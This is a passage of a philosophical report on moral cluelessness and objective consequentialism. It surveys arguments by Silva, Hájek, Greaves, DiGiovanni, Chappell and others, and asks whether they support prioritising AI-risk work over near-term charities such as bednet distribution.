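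Silva then changes the lottery to resemble history. Your ticket is a string of ten digits, each from 1 to 5, so there are nearly ten million possible strings. On each of ten days, a different person picks the next digit of the winning number and then chooses who will pick the one after. The organisers tell each person the previous digit and encourage them to pick a different one, but do not force them to. You cannot calculate your exact chance of winning, though it is obviously tiny. Silva thinks you still do not know that you will lose, because you could have won if a few people had decided slightly differently.

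The long-run effects of a terrible act also depend on many people's decisions. Silva's example is the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. The shooting could easily have tipped the country towards stricter gun laws, or made people readier to report a dangerous acquaintance, and so prevented more deaths than it caused. It could also have prevented the birth of a future dictator. Each outcome may be very unlikely, but if objective consequentialism is true, the belief that the shooting was wrong is like the belief that your lottery ticket has lost.

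If Silva is right, there is a principled difference between the two cases that Dorsey compares. You could not easily have been a brain in a vat, because the world would have to be very different. Your belief that you have hands is therefore safe, even though you cannot prove the sceptic wrong, whereas the belief that the shooting led to a worse history is not safe.

Silva also argues that if objective consequentialism is true, we cannot even justifiably believe that such acts are wrong. This argument is more controversial because it requires a close link between justification and knowledge. On one view he considers, a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Someone who thinks you can justifiably believe that your lottery ticket has lost, without knowing it, will reject this view.

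If the link holds, however, it threatens the evidence for consequentialism. People often support a moral theory by showing that it explains judgements they already trust, such as that massacres are wrong. If C is objective consequentialism and J is a set of such judgements that it would explain, the reasoning is that C is more probable given J than it was before, or P(C | J) > P(C). But we can use J as evidence only if we are justified in believing it. According to Silva, we are not justified if C is true, though we may be if C is false. J can then support C only if C is false. He concludes that once we notice this, J should either lower our confidence in consequentialism or leave it unchanged.

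Realists do not usually face this difficulty. Explaining what we see by supposing that there are objects around us gives us no reason to distrust our eyes. A defender of the parity could answer that the sceptic does give us such a reason, and that realists remain realists anyway. But the sceptic's reason comes from a demanding view of knowledge that many realists reject, whereas Silva's comes partly from what consequentialism makes relevant to rightness.

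### What else could support the theory?

Silva makes an exception for judgements about imaginary cases, because we can stipulate their long-run consequences. Slater's closed scenarios would do this by ruling out remote effects. Silva worries that using such cases may be circular, presumably because people who judge an act right because of its stipulated results may already be assuming consequentialism. The cases can also count against the theory. In a familiar one, a surgeon can save five patients by secretly killing a sixth for his organs. Consequentialists often answer that in real life the killing would do wider damage. They cannot give this answer in a closed scenario, and most people still think the surgeon should not kill the patient.

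Perl reaches a conclusion close to Silva's without using lotteries. His main target is rule consequentialism, which says that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind partly by appealing to cases, including one in which you and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage and you can save the child's life only by crushing another person's toe without his consent. Parfit thought this would be justified, but few of us have any idea how the world would go if everyone accepted a rule that allowed it. Perl compares relying on a judgement like Parfit's to relying on an opinion about tax policy that you hold only because of your social class. He argues that neither judgement depends on the facts that would make it true.

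Perl and Silva disagree about rule consequentialism. Silva counts it among the theories that make it easier to justify our moral judgements, because it does not rank individual acts by their long-run results. Perl thinks rule consequentialists are especially vulnerable to the cluelessness argument. He seems right, since the effects of everyone accepting a rule reach at least as far into the future as the effects of one act. An expected-value version would need separate treatment, but Perl doubts that ordinary people know enough about expected consequences either.

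He thinks act consequentialists are in less trouble, because they tend to rely on abstract principles, for example that more good is better than less and that we should do as much good as we can. We can find these principles plausible without knowing the future. This also suggests the best answer to Silva: an objective consequentialist can accept the theory because of its principles and treat our judgements about massacres as useful guidance that may turn out to be mistaken. Dorsey's comparison doesn't provide those principles. If it succeeds, it removes an objection, but she still needs a reason to believe the theory.

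### Does a moral theory have to guide us?

Realism is an account of what exists, and nobody consults it before deciding what to do. Many people expect a moral theory to help with that decision. On their view, a moral theory is defective if it makes facts about rightness unknowable, even if realism can allow unknowable facts about the world without being defective.

Chappell, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, rejects the demand, arguing that we have to settle what fundamentally matters before we ask whether we can reliably track it. This is close to Dorsey's comparison. If future people's happiness matters, our inability to predict it does not make it matter less. The argument is convincing about value, but rightness may be different. We can agree that an unforeseeable famine would be terrible without agreeing that someone who caused it by stopping to tie her shoelace acted wrongly.

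Another reply is that no theory could fully satisfy the demand. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, defends Timothy Williamson's argument about the limits of what we can know, even about our own minds. She uses the theme of "epistemic fragility" to describe how our knowledge of whether we are violating ethical norms depends on forces outside our control. For example, someone trying to follow the rule that you should never break a promise may unknowingly break one that they forgot through no fault of their own. Even someone who tries only to maximise expected value on her evidence can misjudge what her evidence supports.

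Examples like these show that a true moral theory may sometimes leave us ignorant of what is right, but not that it could do so nearly all the time. People who try to keep their promises generally succeed, and they usually know whether they have. An objective consequentialist can still give people a decision procedure and blame them for ignoring it. But then all the guidance comes from the procedure, which also settles most questions of blame, and it is hard to see why we should use "wrong" for something else. Slater suggests that our dissatisfaction with accepting widespread ignorance may reveal something about what we demand from a moral theory. If we want "right" and "wrong" to mark a distinction that people can try to respect, realism about the physical world is a poor model for ethics.

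### Are there any hidden facts?

So far, both sides have assumed that there is a fact about which act would have been best and that our only problem is finding out what it is. Hájek denies this. Suppose you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. Strictly speaking, going to the pub has no consequences, because you did not go. To compare the two acts, we have to ask what would have happened if you had gone.

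If the world contains chancy events, the first coin that somebody would have tossed after you reached the pub might have landed heads or tails. Hájek therefore thinks it is not true that the coin would have landed heads, and not true that it would have landed tails. The same applies to which sperm would have fertilised the egg at the next conception, and to everything that would have depended on that.

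Determinism does not settle what would have happened if you had gone to the pub, because that condition leaves open how you would have gone. You might have walked in 17 milliseconds past a given second, or 18, and the difference could change who is born. There is no fact about which it would have been. A consequentialist could evaluate exact arrival times instead, but nobody can choose between them. Even if God told you that arriving at the 17th millisecond would bring about a golden age, you could not time your steps that precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness and thinks it is worse than cluelessness. He also doubts that your exact arrival time would fix the future, because the future would also depend on the exact state of everything else in the world.

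He concludes that "the world itself is clueless". Lenman had already wondered, in a single sentence, whether talk of such vast alternative histories might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts".

This is a serious problem for the parity, because the realist view that facts can exist without our knowing them does not help if the facts do not exist. Hájek also avoids the awkward position, since he does not infer that there are no facts from our inability to know them. He can be as much of a realist about coins as anyone while denying that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. To answer him, Dorsey would need to defend the existence of these particular facts. Some philosophers do so by adopting a view that Hájek calls counterfactism, which holds that for any supposition, one complete history would have been actual if the supposition were true, and that basic facts about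 the world make this so. Hájek takes the view seriously but finds it very hard to believe.

A consequentialist could also judge acts by the objective chances of what might have happened, rather than by what would have happened. Hájek gives an example in which this helps. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions of people would die if he connected it, because the coin might land tails. A consequentialist who looks only at what would happen can therefore count the risk but not the deaths, while one who looks at chances can count a one-in-two chance of billions of deaths. The chances of events centuries from now are presumably as hard for us to know as the events themselves, so Dorsey's comparison could also help defend this version of consequentialism.

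### Rival theories

Greaves lists Dorsey among the philosophers who appear to regard cluelessness as a problem only for consequentialism. If she is right that cluelessness affects every plausible moral theory, critics of consequentialism may face the same objection to their own theories, even if the comparison with realism fails.

Suppose a critic believes that we should keep our promises unless breaking one would do much more good. She has promised to drive a friend to the airport. Whether she leaves on time will affect which children strangers conceive, and so may save or end a million lives. If all those lives count, she has no idea whether she ought to keep her promise. Silva makes the same point about his own argument, which he says applies to any theory on which consequences determine the moral status of at least some acts.

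The critic can avoid this problem by holding that only effects she could foresee affect what she ought to do. Perl thinks his argument supports theories of this general kind, on which right and wrong depend only on facts that ordinary people can know, and he gives W. D. Ross's as an example. But a consequentialist can respond similarly by ranking acts by their expected value. Cluelessness is then no objection to consequentialism as such, unless unforeseeable effects also make expected value impossible to estimate.

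## Does Dorsey's reply help those who put AI risk first?

When Dorsey wrote in 2012, the debate was about whether consequentialism could be true if we can hardly ever know which acts it makes right. Since 2016 it has turned to the more practical question of whether anyone can justify a choice by its long-run effects. This question matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should be a main concern, or the main one, when we choose what to do. Many of them put AI risk first, the danger that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. To defend that priority, they need a reason to think that money spent on reducing AI risk does more good than the same money spent on, say, fighting malaria.

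### Reasons on both sides

Greaves began this later debate. She thinks indifference solves the problem of simple cluelessness, but that it cannot help with complex cluelessness, which arises when a choice between two acts meets three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the other's.
2. We also have some reasons to think the opposite.
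3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

("Unforeseeable" is a loose word here, since we can foresee such effects well enough to argue about them.)

Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donated money and time. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children at low cost. The standard calculation counts the benefit to each child of perhaps another 60 years of life. But saving a child also adds a person to the population, and that person may have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents choose to have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Even if we knew that the nets increased the population, people disagree about whether the world has too many people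 or too few. The effects on everyone else could easily be larger than the benefit to the child, and we do not know whether they are good or bad.

The principle of indifference does not help here because the arguments that the world is overpopulated do not match the arguments that it is underpopulated in the way the stories about the old lady match each other. Arguments for overpopulation concern matters such as pressure on the environment, while arguments for underpopulation concern matters such as new ideas. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

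### Three rules for imprecise credences

A traditional Bayesian would say that a rational donor settles on a probability for each possibility and then calculates. Greaves accepts that this may be correct, but explores an alternative on which the donor should have imprecise credences. The donor's state of belief is then a set of probability functions, containing every function that the donor's evidence supports at least as well as any other.

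Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor can fund research on AI risk or give to a near-term charity that will save 200 lives. Suppose also that the charity has no other effects, and that the research matters only because it changes the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The donor's set contains two probability functions. On the optimistic one, the research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in eight million, which saves an expected 1,000 lives. On the pessimistic one, the research speeds up the development of dangerous systems and raises the chance by one in twenty million, which causes an expected 400 deaths.

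| | Optimistic function | Pessimistic function |
|---|---|---|
| Fund AI-risk research | +1,000 lives | −400 lives |
| Give to the near-term charity | +200 lives | +200 lives |

Greaves considers three rules for deciding which acts are permissible:

- **Liberal:** an act is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. Neither option beats the other on both functions, so the donor may choose either.
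- **Restrictive:** an act is permissible only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function in the set. The charity beats the research on the pessimistic function and loses to it on the optimistic one, so both options are impermissible.
- **Supervaluational:** an act is definitely permissible if it is permissible on every function, definitely impermissible if it is impermissible on every function, and otherwise neither. In the example, it is definitely true that the donor must choose one particular option, but there is no fact about which one. (Greaves's written definition of definite permissibility repeats the liberal test, but her discussion requires this version.)

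Greaves prefers the supervaluational rule because it best explains why such choices are uncomfortable. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either, but most of us would just pick one. The liberal rule makes the donor's choice look equally easy, since it permits both options. Greaves thinks the restrictive rule does little better, because if every option is wrong and nothing more can be said, the donor may as well pick arbitrarily. Under the supervaluational rule, the donor wants to do what is permissible, but there is no settled fact about which options are.

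None of the three rules requires the donor to put AI risk first. To get that result, she has to weight the two functions. If the optimistic function gets weight w, the expected number of lives saved by the research is 1,000w − 400(1 − w), which exceeds 200 when w is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Defenders of imprecise credences deny that her evidence settles whether w is above or below that figure.

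### From bednets to AI

Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" (2020) uses this approach to challenge effective altruists' priority rankings. He combines very imprecise credences about the far future with the maximality rule, which is essentially Greaves's liberal rule. If our credences are as imprecise as he thinks they should be, it is indeterminate whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does good overall. Donors then have no obligation to prefer it to charities that effective altruists rank far lower.

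One response is to choose projects that aim at the far future from the start. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) reports that Greaves recommended this in a 2020 lecture, suggesting work to reduce the risk of human extinction or a permanent dystopia. She and William MacAskill also argue that imprecision does not undermine the case for longtermism. They think no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, so they would remove the pessimistic function from the invented example.

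Friederich thinks that aiming at the far future can make complex cluelessness worse. He distinguishes sensitive causes, which work only if many other details are just right, from insensitive ones, which work in a wide range of conditions. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, whereas helping the old lady leads to a particular child's birth only if countless other things happen as they did. Complex cluelessness typically arises when an act has several insensitive effects, some good and some bad.

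He argues that we can investigate these effects one at a time for bednets. The charity evaluator GiveWell studied whether free nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, cause unfairness within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Population growth has also not led to the catastrophes that pessimists predicted in the 1960s. We usually can't check long-term projects in this way. One of Friederich's examples is a developer that tries to make AI safer by staying ahead of less careful competitors. Its work could create dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

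Friederich makes a good case that long-term projects are prone to backfire, but his defence of near-term charity is less complete. GiveWell looked at effects over years or decades, while Greaves was asking about effects over all time. We can learn little from the market for bednets about whether a larger population is better over the next ten thousand years.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

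Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we cannot rank any two acts by their total consequences. His main reason is that we are unaware of many possible outcomes and can describe others only in outline. A phrase like "AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in value. Someone rolling a die doesn't know every detail either, but she cares only about which number comes up. An impartial altruist cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live, which depends on the details that the outline leaves out.

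He gives a worked example about AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Suppose this work lowers the chance that AI systems take over and settle space by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point and the chance that malevolent humans do so by 0.1. The remaining 0.9 points go to other futures, worth 0 on his scale. If a future under AI is worth 0.7, one under benevolent humans 2.0 and one under malevolent humans −0.2, the net effect is

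−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058

But if the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122, and the research does harm. DiGiovanni thinks the value could be this low because humans might reflect less carefully than AI systems before fixing their values, or cooperate less well. He also doubts that we know how control research affects the probabilities, since it might make companies complacent, speed up AI development or draw people away from more useful work.

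His example shows that whether control research comes out as beneficial or harmful depends on judgements that are very hard to defend. It cannot show that the research is harmful, because he calls his figures wild guesses. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that no reasonable person would value a future under benevolent humans less than a third as much as one under AI. DiGiovanni would then ask what evidence rules out that valuation.

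In June 2026 he restated the argument with three premises, which Chappell quotes in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. In simpler words, they are:

1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting this idealised self to rank either act higher, or to rank them equally.
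3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

So we are never justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. DiGiovanni thinks honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. But longtermists who put AI risk first usually appeal to the impartial good, which he thinks gives them no more reason to prioritize AI risk than to look after their own families.

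### Is this too sceptical?

Chappell replies that DiGiovanni has confused difficulty with cluelessness. Someone facing a hard question may have no answer yet, but can hope to find one. If we are clueless in the philosophical sense, nobody could reasonably judge the matter, however carefully they investigated. Chappell thinks we should be more confident in some judgements that contradict DiGiovanni's conclusion than in his three premises taken together. One such judgement is that starting a nuclear war would be worse in expectation than not starting one.

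He also denies that our lack of a method for choosing a precise probability shows that there is no correct one. In the invented example, the evidence might support a weight of 60 per cent for the optimistic function even if the donor cannot explain how to reach that figure. This is possible, but the donor would still need some reason to think her own guess was close to the correct figure.

A commenter on Chappell's essay pressed this point by imagining an "Anti-Richard", who judges that nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful or because aliens with better values would replace us. The commenter asked why we should trust Richard Chappell over him. Chappell answered that the same question applies to any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that we can only examine the arguments and use our judgement. The commenter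 replied that we have good reason to trust our judgement about jumping off cliffs, because people who misjudged cliffs died. Nothing similar has trained our judgement about the total effects of nuclear war over all time.

Chappell also proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. This is a plausible default, and it would help him with the case of nuclear war. It gives less support to work on AI risk, because a charity that saves children has a visible benefit, whereas research on AI risk may show none for decades. A donor who relied on this principle alone might well choose the bednets.

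### Coin tosses and brackets

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, ran an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and published selected entries during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) reports that the forum received 76 essays and that Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, said that the entries had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000.

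Thornley argues that imprecise credences still allow us to rule out many acts. Suppose the donor in the invented example can also fund a campaign to pause AI development, which loses an expected 400 lives on the optimistic function and saves 1,000 on the pessimistic one. She cannot rank either the research or the campaign above the charity. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the research and the campaign, she saves an expected (1,000 − 400) / 2 = 300 lives on both functions, while the charity saves 200. She is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the charity.

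Thornley generalises this. Under standard assumptions, if an act does not have the highest expected value on any function in the set, some random mixture of other acts beats it on all of them. He proposes that we avoid such acts and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one function. (One of the assumptions is that the set includes averages of its members. If the charity saved 350 lives, it would be best on an even average of the two functions, and the coin toss would no longer beat it.)

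In this example, Thornley's rule favours work on AI risk over the charity, but it supports the research and the campaign against that research equally. Clifton similarly objects that working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that recommends leaving and campaigning for a pause. He does not think being best on a single function is enough to override other moral considerations.

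Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, wants to replace the yes-or-no maximality rule with degrees of preference. One of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of half of each range's width. With only the original two options, the research ranges from −400 to 1,000, so its midpoint is 300 and half its width is 700. The charity is fixed at 200, so the score is (300 − 200) / 700, or about 0.14 in favour of the research. Clifton doubts that this would work in practice, because nobody knows where the ranges end. If the pessimistic figure were −700 instead of −400, the research's midpoint would fall to 150 and the formula would favour the charity.

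Another approach is to set aside, or "bracket", the effects we are clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions. On the bottom-up version, we ignore each possible beneficiary for whom we have no idea which act would be better, and decide based on everyone else. On the top-down version, we look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which we can compare the acts. A child at risk of malaria is clearly better off with a net, but we may have no idea what the net will do for anyone in the year 3000. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over longtermist ones.

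Both versions can produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The bottom-up version can also favour an act that would turn out worse overall whatever happened. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, is pessimistic about getting practical advice from the best-motivated versions. Aldred and Tremlett report that he thinks giving to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and that we remain clueless about the balance.

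Bracketing need not rule out all work on AI risk, since an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. If we had good evidence that some project made those people safer, we could support it for their sake. But that would be a near-term argument, and the project would have to compete with malaria prevention on the number of present lives saved.

### Does the comparison with scepticism carry over?

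Dorsey's paper is about whether consequentialism is true, and the application to AI risk is this report's own analysis. In its original form, his argument does not help those who put AI risk first. A consequentialist can keep her theory by admitting that she does not know which acts are right. A donor who wants to put AI risk first cannot admit this, because she would have to give up her claim that research on AI risk does more good than bednets. Believing that there is a fact about which does more good does not help her find out what it is.

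She might try a different parity. People who cannot refute the sceptic still look for cars before crossing the road, and nobody thinks them unreasonable. Perhaps donors who cannot refute DiGiovanni can carry on funding AI-risk research. Greaves gives this some support by pointing out that ordinary decisions also meet her three conditions. People choosing a degree, or deciding whether to have children, have good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Most of them use their judgement and are not especially troubled. Greaves suggests that effective altruists may be wrong to worry more, or that her three conditions may not explain their discomfort.

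But a couple can decide to have a child without thinking that childless couples have made a mistake. The everyday comparison shows at most that a donor may fund AI-risk research, which the liberal rule already allowed. The claim that AI risk should come first for anyone trying to do the most good is stronger, and needs evidence that favours AI risk over the alternatives.

The road case also differs from AI-risk research because the sceptic gives the pedestrian no evidence that the cars are an illusion, whereas critics of AI-risk work can describe specific ways in which it might backfire, some of them plausible. The donor is more like a pedestrian who hears from one engineer that a bridge is safe and from another that it is about to collapse. She would be unreasonable to ignore the second engineer because she also ignores the sceptic. The parity does work against far-fetched stories in which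 a grant produces a future dictator, but those are cases of simple cluelessness, which indifference could already handle.

The parity is most useful against DiGiovanni's general conclusion. He claims that we cannot justify any preference between acts by their total consequences, including the preference for avoiding a nuclear war. A longtermist can follow Moore and reply that she is more confident in this preference than in the premises of the argument against it. Even if she is right, she has shown only that we can compare some acts. She still needs evidence about the particular acts she wants to rank, including whether the research she funds will slow down or speed up the development of dangerous AI systems.
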